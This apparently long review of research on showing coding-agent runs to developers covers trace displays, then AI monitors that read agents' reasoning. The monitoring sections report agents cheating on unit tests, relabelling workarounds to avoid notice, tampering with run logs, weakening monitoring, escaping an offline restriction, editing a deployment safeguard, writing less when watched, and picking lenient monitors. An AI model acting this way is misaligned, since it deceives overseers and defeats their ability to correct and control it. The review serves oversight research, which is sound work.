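| | Raw trace | Raw trace and chatbot explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: time to understand the failure | 8.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min |
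| Developers: accuracy about the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: quality of proposed fix (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Developers: confidence (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Others: time to understand the failure | 12.8 min | 7.1 min | 4.2 min |
| Others: accuracy about the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: quality of proposed fix (1 to 5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Others: confidence (1 to 7) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

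Speed, accuracy and confidence all improved with the structured report. The abstract also gives a 73% gain in the accuracy of proposed fixes, but that number doesn't follow from the averages in the table.

The gains are large partly because the report named a cause and recommended a fix, and participants were then asked to name a cause and propose a fix. The reviewers who scored the proposals noticed that the recommendations had directly improved them. Such help is fine if the goal is to repair agents quickly, but the gains measure the quality of the system's diagnosis at least as much as the reader's ability to find an error.

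The system chose the right category for 26 of the 32 failures, so it misclassified nearly one in five. Joshi gives no separate results for readers who saw a wrong diagnosis, which would be the important test. Confidence was 6.1 out of 7, so many of them might have accepted it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* supports this concern, because its display of requirements and assumptions raised confidence among people who had missed an error.

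The failures were also unusually obvious. In 18 of the 32, the agent reached its limit on attempts, which Joshi had set as low as one in some runs. Only two failures were logic errors in the code. Every participant also knew that the run had failed, whereas the hardest part of reviewing an agent's patch is often noticing that it is wrong.

### Choices that nobody asked for

Some mistakes happen because the request leaves something out. If it doesn't specify whether a €50 threshold applies before or after discounts, for example, the agent has to choose. Ordinary traces rarely make such choices easy to find. All 12 researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why.

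*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of the alternatives an agent didn't take. The agent wrote code to analyse data, but the 48 participants judged its statistical results rather than software. The two tasks were about whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win a fight. For each task, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from positive to negative.

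Each participant saw a single analysis for one task and several for the other. The single analysis always gave the highest or lowest of the nine results. The display with several showed a grid, with the results along the top and the choices behind each one below. Participants gave their own estimate before and after, and the researchers calculated how far they had moved towards the extreme result:

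weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (extreme result − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 10, the agent's result is 30, and their final estimate is 25. They moved 15 of the 20 points toward the agent's result, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the agent, and 1 means they adopted its result.

| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses | Interval |
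|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 s | 103 to 173 s |
| Difficulty of the material (1 to 9) | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 |
| Difficulty caused by the display (1 to 9) | +0.41 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| Effort that helped people learn (1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to 0.51 |

In the example, lowering the weight by 0.28 would reduce the final estimate from 25 to about 19. This is a substantial drop in deference (standardised effect −0.63), and it took more than two minutes of review.

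People seldom came up with alternatives without help. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis. This is a good argument for showing alternatives instead of expecting reviewers to think of them. Three may be enough, since showing nine made no clear further difference.

But people can defer less without finding more errors. Someone who became equally sceptical of correct and incorrect patches would gain nothing. These tasks had no single right answer, and the researchers chose extreme results to make the effect easier to see. They also dropped some outlying scores without having planned to, and didn't measure how much extra computation it took to produce the alternatives.

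### Showing the choices while the agent works

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily, including four software engineers. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the traces hard to follow, and watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven looked at their phones or social media.

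Researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto built a side panel called Sidecar. A second model reads the agent's run as it happens and lists choices that the user's request left open, along with ideas to explore. Each item links to the evidence behind it, such as a piece of code. Users can ask the panel questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without. Half used a coding agent, Antigravity 2.0, to build small web tools and games, and the other half made videos. With Sidecar, they spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. They also reported feeling less distracted, but their median rating for mental demand was higher, at 5.0 out of 7 compared with 2.5.

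It is less clear that Sidecar helped participants notice the agent's choices. The median rating for noticing unrequested choices rose from 5 to 6 out of 7, but this difference could be due to chance. In interviews, six participants said they had discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and stepped in. The researchers didn't compare what people noticed with a full list of the agent's choices, and they didn't measure deference or the correctness of the finished work.

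Sidecar seems to make people more likely to look at all, which is the third link in the chain. It may also change what they look at, since many participants paid more attention to the panel than to the code. They could easily miss a choice that the second model left out. Which choices the panel should list also depends on the reader. One designer didn't care which algorithm the agent chose but wanted to know where it got the font and spacing.

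People may still defer to an agent that offers them choices. One researcher interviewed for *Atlas* sometimes received a structured list of options with reasons, and reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time. Those recommendations may usually have been good, but a list with a recommended option can increase deference as well as reduce it.

### Recorded evidence and added text

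The displays differ in how much new text they add to the record, and the studies measured different benefits:

| Display | What it adds | Speed | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | A map of recorded actions | Faster | Better | Not measured |
| AgentStepper | Recorded diffs and model-written summaries | Not measured | Better at finding bugs, little change in understanding | People felt more successful |
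| Joshi's reports | Model-written causes and fixes, with a diagram | Faster | Better | Higher |
| Path maps | Alternative analyses with results, code and model-written reasons | Slower | No single right answer | Little change in stated certainty |
| Sidecar | Model-written lists of choices, linked to evidence | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The AgentStepper result for confidence calls for some caution because people's median score was only three percentage points higher, even though they felt significantly more successful at understanding the run.

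VibeTrace offers the best evidence for displays based on recorded actions, and Joshi's study the best evidence for added explanations. No experiment has compared the two approaches on the same failures. A clear advantage of recorded actions is that readers can use them to check the agent's account. An added explanation also needs checking, but it can save time by showing readers where to look.

The shipping bug would be hard to find with any of these displays. VibeTrace's map, like the action log, would show that the agent never opened `invoice.py`, but only a reader who thought to check would notice. AgentStepper's diff for step 4 would show the same correct line as the final diff. There would probably be no failure report, because nobody would know the run had failed.

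A list of unrequested choices might work better if it included "changed the rule only in `shipping.py`", since that could remind the developer about invoices. But if the second model made the same mistake as the agent about the code, it might write "updated the shared shipping rule" and reassure the developer. Links to evidence would help here, because a display that required a source for every claim about the code would have none for the claim about `invoice.py`.

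## Can a second AI model read the reasoning for people, and will newer models still write it down?

A second AI model can read an agent's reasoning for people, and AI companies already use such models to monitor their own agents. These monitors usually catch more when they can read the reasoning as well as the actions, but in one recent test a monitor missed far more violations when it could read the reasoning. Newer agents still write out their reasoning on long, hard tasks, but they tend to write less than older models did on easier ones. Without writing out any reasoning, they can also solve much harder problems than older models could.

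### From a flagged run to a person

A monitor model reads another model's run and flags anything that looks wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that AI companies, outside groups and governments already use monitors. A monitor can read every run in full, which people can't do when the reasoning for a single task may take two hours to read.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring that covers all of Astra's work with tools, both inside the company and for customers. The internal version works roughly like this:

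1. The monitor reads the user's request, the raw chain of thought, the tool calls and their results.
2. It decides whether the agent misbehaved and, if so, how seriously.
3. The system gives each problem a priority. The top priority pages OpenAI's security team, and the rest are less urgent.
4. A person looks at the case and can stop the run.

The ranking matters because there are too many flags to read. In a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, the monitor flagged minor problems in 13.62% of Astra's runs, or about 7,400, and serious ones in only 34. In one serious case, the agent changed the deployment script to add an exception to a safeguard that allowed deployments only from a project's main branch.

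A monitor can also flag a problem too late. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual practice as reading the whole session after the task has ended. Even a quick alert helps only if people act on it quickly. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around a restriction that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the company didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later.

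### How researchers score a monitor

A monitor can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, so researchers measure two rates:

sensitivity = violations flagged / all violations

specificity = clean runs left alone / all clean runs

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 runs, 50 of which contain a violation:

| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean run | 95 | 855 | 950 |

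Its sensitivity is 40/50, or 0.80, and its specificity is 855/950, or 0.90. The geometric mean combines them:

g-mean = √(0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.85

OpenAI reports the square of this number, which is 0.72 here. A monitor scores well only if both rates are high. A monitor that never flagged anything would judge about 95% of these runs correctly but score zero. One that flagged runs by tossing a coin would have a squared score of about 0.25.

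How rare violations are affects the reviewer's workload, even though it doesn't affect the score. In the table, 40 of the 135 flags (30%) are real. If only five runs in 1,000 contained a violation, the same monitor would flag four of them along with about 100 clean runs. A reviewer who kept opening false alarms might stop taking the flags seriously.

Measuring a monitor's sensitivity also requires violations that someone has already found. UK AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples people had identified by hand. Because the monitor may still miss cases, the institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums.

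### Actions, reasoning or both

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues compared monitors that had access to different evidence, and OpenAI used the same set of tests for Astra. In each test, an agent does a task, a monitor model answers a question about what the agent did, and the researchers compare the answer with the known truth. Some questions are about whether a hint influenced the agent, some are about which steps it took, and others are about the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

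| What the monitor sees, besides the request | Squared score for GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most reasoning lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and final output only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

In these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same ranking of monitors for small open models. In several of its examples, the reasoning stated how a hint had affected the choice, but the final answer left this out.

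How much the reasoning helps a monitor depends on what the monitor is looking for. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough that a monitor can flag them without seeing the agent's reasoning. Actions are less informative when an agent does poor work, because a deliberate failure can look just like an honest mistake.

In the best-known early result in coding, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2025 that reading a model's reasoning exposed cheating better than reading its actions alone. The cheating included writing code that bypassed the unit tests (small automated checks) it was supposed to pass. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses this case as its example of something worth monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites the OpenAI study both as evidence that reasoning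 can help a monitor and as a warning that training can change what a model writes.

Models now disclose less than they did then. In 2026, AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security. Some considered in their reasoning whether an action counted as cheating, then took it anyway. When AISI asked them afterwards, fewer than half of their answers both named what they had done and called it wrong.

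The wording has changed too. On a set of impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described a workaround as bypassing the rules, while Astra often described it as ordinary modularisation (splitting code into separate parts). OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor that relied on the description could easily approve the workaround.

The monitor also flagged some runs whose final result was clean, because Sol had written candidly about tricks it tried and then reversed.

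### When the reasoning made a monitor worse

The clearest result against reading the reasoning comes from an AISI test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra monitored simulated runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

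That is a drop in sensitivity from 81% to 49%. Exame doesn't report false alarms, so we can't calculate the combined score. The version with the reasoning could have scored higher overall only if the actions-only version had raised false alarms on more than about 40% of clean runs.

According to Exame, the system card also omits how many records the comparison covered and why the monitor got worse. With 20 violations in each condition, a gap about this large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten, but with 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

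AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, so a monitor might accept an argument for the same reasons the agent did. AISI couldn't easily rule this out because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI objected that this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

The reasoning may also have given the monitor an innocent explanation for an action that would have looked suspicious on its own. People in the web-search experiments made a similar mistake when they accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed sensible. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue to a problem.

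An ideal monitor would never do worse with more evidence, because it could ignore whatever didn't help. The result therefore shows that this monitor used the reasoning badly, though the reasoning may still have contained useful information. One possible remedy is to have the monitor judge the actions first, then read the reasoning, and flag the run if either looks wrong. That would keep every catch from the actions-only check but would probably raise more false alarms. Repeating the test with another company's monitor would help show whether shared blind spots caused the problem.

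### Solving problems without writing the steps

Everything so far assumes that the model writes down its reasoning. But a model can do some of its reasoning while it computes each token, without writing it out. Written steps let it reason for longer, because it can read back its intermediate results. As models get better at reasoning without written steps, they need them less.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the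 model took.

An outside test had a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of tasks that Astra can complete with a 50% success rate without written reasoning, measured by how long they take a person. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

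In the shipping example, a developer with `invoice.py` open would need perhaps a minute to see that the file has its own copy of the rule. Minutes of competition maths don't convert directly into minutes of programming, but a belief about one file seems simple enough for a model to form without writing it down. The model might then never write the false sentence about invoices, even in the raw chain of thought from which the summary is made.

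These tests prevented the models from writing out their reasoning, so they show what the models can do without it, not how often they leave it out when free to write. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning completely. But at the medium effort setting, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. A monitor that read only the reasoning also did worse on almost every test.

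### Control over what gets written

A model that still writes its reasoning might be able to choose what goes into it. Researchers measure this with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

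Longer texts are harder to control, so the scores are comparable only at similar lengths. OpenAI gives these for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Reasoning texts that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, Shivam reported scores of 0.1% to about 15.4% for the 13 models in that earlier study. Shivam doesn't indicate that the scores were matched by length, so we can't use the difference between 15.4% and 60.9% to measure how much control has grown.

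A high control score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's reasoning is less useful to a monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared control scores with monitorability across twelve models. Models that were better at adding things to their reasoning or changing its style were mostly easier to monitor. The ability to leave things out was more worrying because it sometimes went with lower monitorability. Astra improved on all eight types of instruction in OpenAI's test, so its higher score doesn't come only from following instructions about capital letters.

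AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to keep doing so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

Models show some signs of responding to being watched. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told a monitor was reading it. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, so it may write differently in everyday work.

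### Why the written record is shrinking

OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause the rise in Astra's control by directly grading the model's chain of thought, and quite confident that a change in architecture isn't responsible. Unlike in earlier models, control grew markedly during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It also rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI hasn't established whether either change caused the other.

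OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If better pretraining is the cause, the trend will be hard to stop, because better pretraining also makes models better at nearly everything else.

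Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that the same parts of a model may produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so rewarding answers that look good could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. Companies may also reward short reasoning to save time and money, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* warns that reasoning cut down to what the task needs can leave out information a monitor needs.

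OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought directly while training some earlier models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

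### What long tasks still put in writing

The decline is smaller on long tasks, which matters for coding agents because their runs can last hundreds of steps. When Astra wrote as much as Sol at longer lengths, most of the difference disappeared on three tests, including the impossible coding tasks. The difference remained on a test of destructive actions and on one about health questions. In some of those cases, Astra's reasoning contained an argument that looked independent, although something else had influenced the answer, as happened in the hint experiments.

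Newer models avoided detection more often than older ones when testers told them to. But OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

A long reasoning trace isn't necessarily a useful record, however. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks, and that training with longer contexts could limit gains in monitorability even when it improved performance. Bürger and colleagues showed that even reasoning the model needs can omit things that influenced it, though they didn't test dangerous behaviour.

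The action record can also be unreliable. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that an agent had successfully altered its reasoning. An action log is dependable only if the agent can't write to it, so a developer who wants one for an audit should keep a copy the agent can't access.

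Companies could also train models to write more informative reasoning, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* recommends making this an explicit goal. OpenAI is looking into this and into monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. It has promised not to accept a further decline beyond some unstated limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well.

Opinion at AISI has shifted within the year. In May 2026, Taylor, the first author of its December report, expressed the personal view that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things. By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI sees no sign that these trends will reverse without intervention.

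### From misconduct to honest bugs

AISI says monitoring should detect mistakes, but most of these tests measure something else, such as whether an agent cheated or whether a hint influenced it. A high score doesn't show that a monitor would notice the invoice bug.

In the misconduct tests, reasoning helps a monitor partly by providing evidence of the agent's intent. Intent matters less to a developer, who has to fix a bad patch whether or not the agent wrote it deliberately. To find out whether the agent's beliefs about the code are true, a monitor has to open the files and run the tests, as the checking agent did in Wang and colleagues' study of faulty claims.

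The agents in that study made false statements in almost every run, so finding false statements isn't enough to identify failed patches. A monitor that flagged every run with a refuted claim would have a squared score of about 0.03 for detecting failed patches, far below the 0.25 for a coin toss.

Bugs do have one advantage over misconduct, which is that they are common. Take the monitor from the worked example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and assume that it could do equally well on both problems:

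| What the monitor looks for | How common it is | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Failed patches, at the rate in Wang and colleagues' study | 47% of runs | 88% |
| Serious misconduct, if all 34 of OpenAI's flags were real | 0.06% of runs | 0.5% |

A monitor with an ordinary false-alarm rate could therefore be worth using for bugs but useless for rare misconduct. No test here shows that a monitor can reach those rates on unintentional bugs. The monitor in Zhao and colleagues' study gave early warning of fewer than three in ten of the runs that went on to fail.

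The research on detecting misconduct applies best to catching agents' false reports about their own work. OpenAI's monitor already checks for overstated confidence and false claims of success, which are among the most common minor problems. A monitor can check a claim like "all 12 tests pass" against the log without judging the agent's intent or understanding the whole project.

Developers who set up their own monitor also have less to work with than the AI companies do. OpenAI's monitor reads the raw chain of thought, while a reviewing model on a customer's machine gets at most a summary, along with the log, the diff and the files. This may not matter much for ordinary bugs, since the monitor has to check the files anyway. Because this kind of review relies less on the reasoning, it would also lose less if newer models wrote less of it down.

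The developer should choose the reviewer instead of leaving it to the agent. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* found that models that could choose their own monitor systematically picked the least strict option, and that they preferred an AI monitor to a human one because they expected it to be the most lenient. A model from another company may be less likely to share the agent's blind spots. For the shipping fix, the developer could give that model the original request and the code, without the agent's reasoning, and ask it to find every place that calculates a shipping charge. A search for the €50 threshold would lead it to `invoice.py`.
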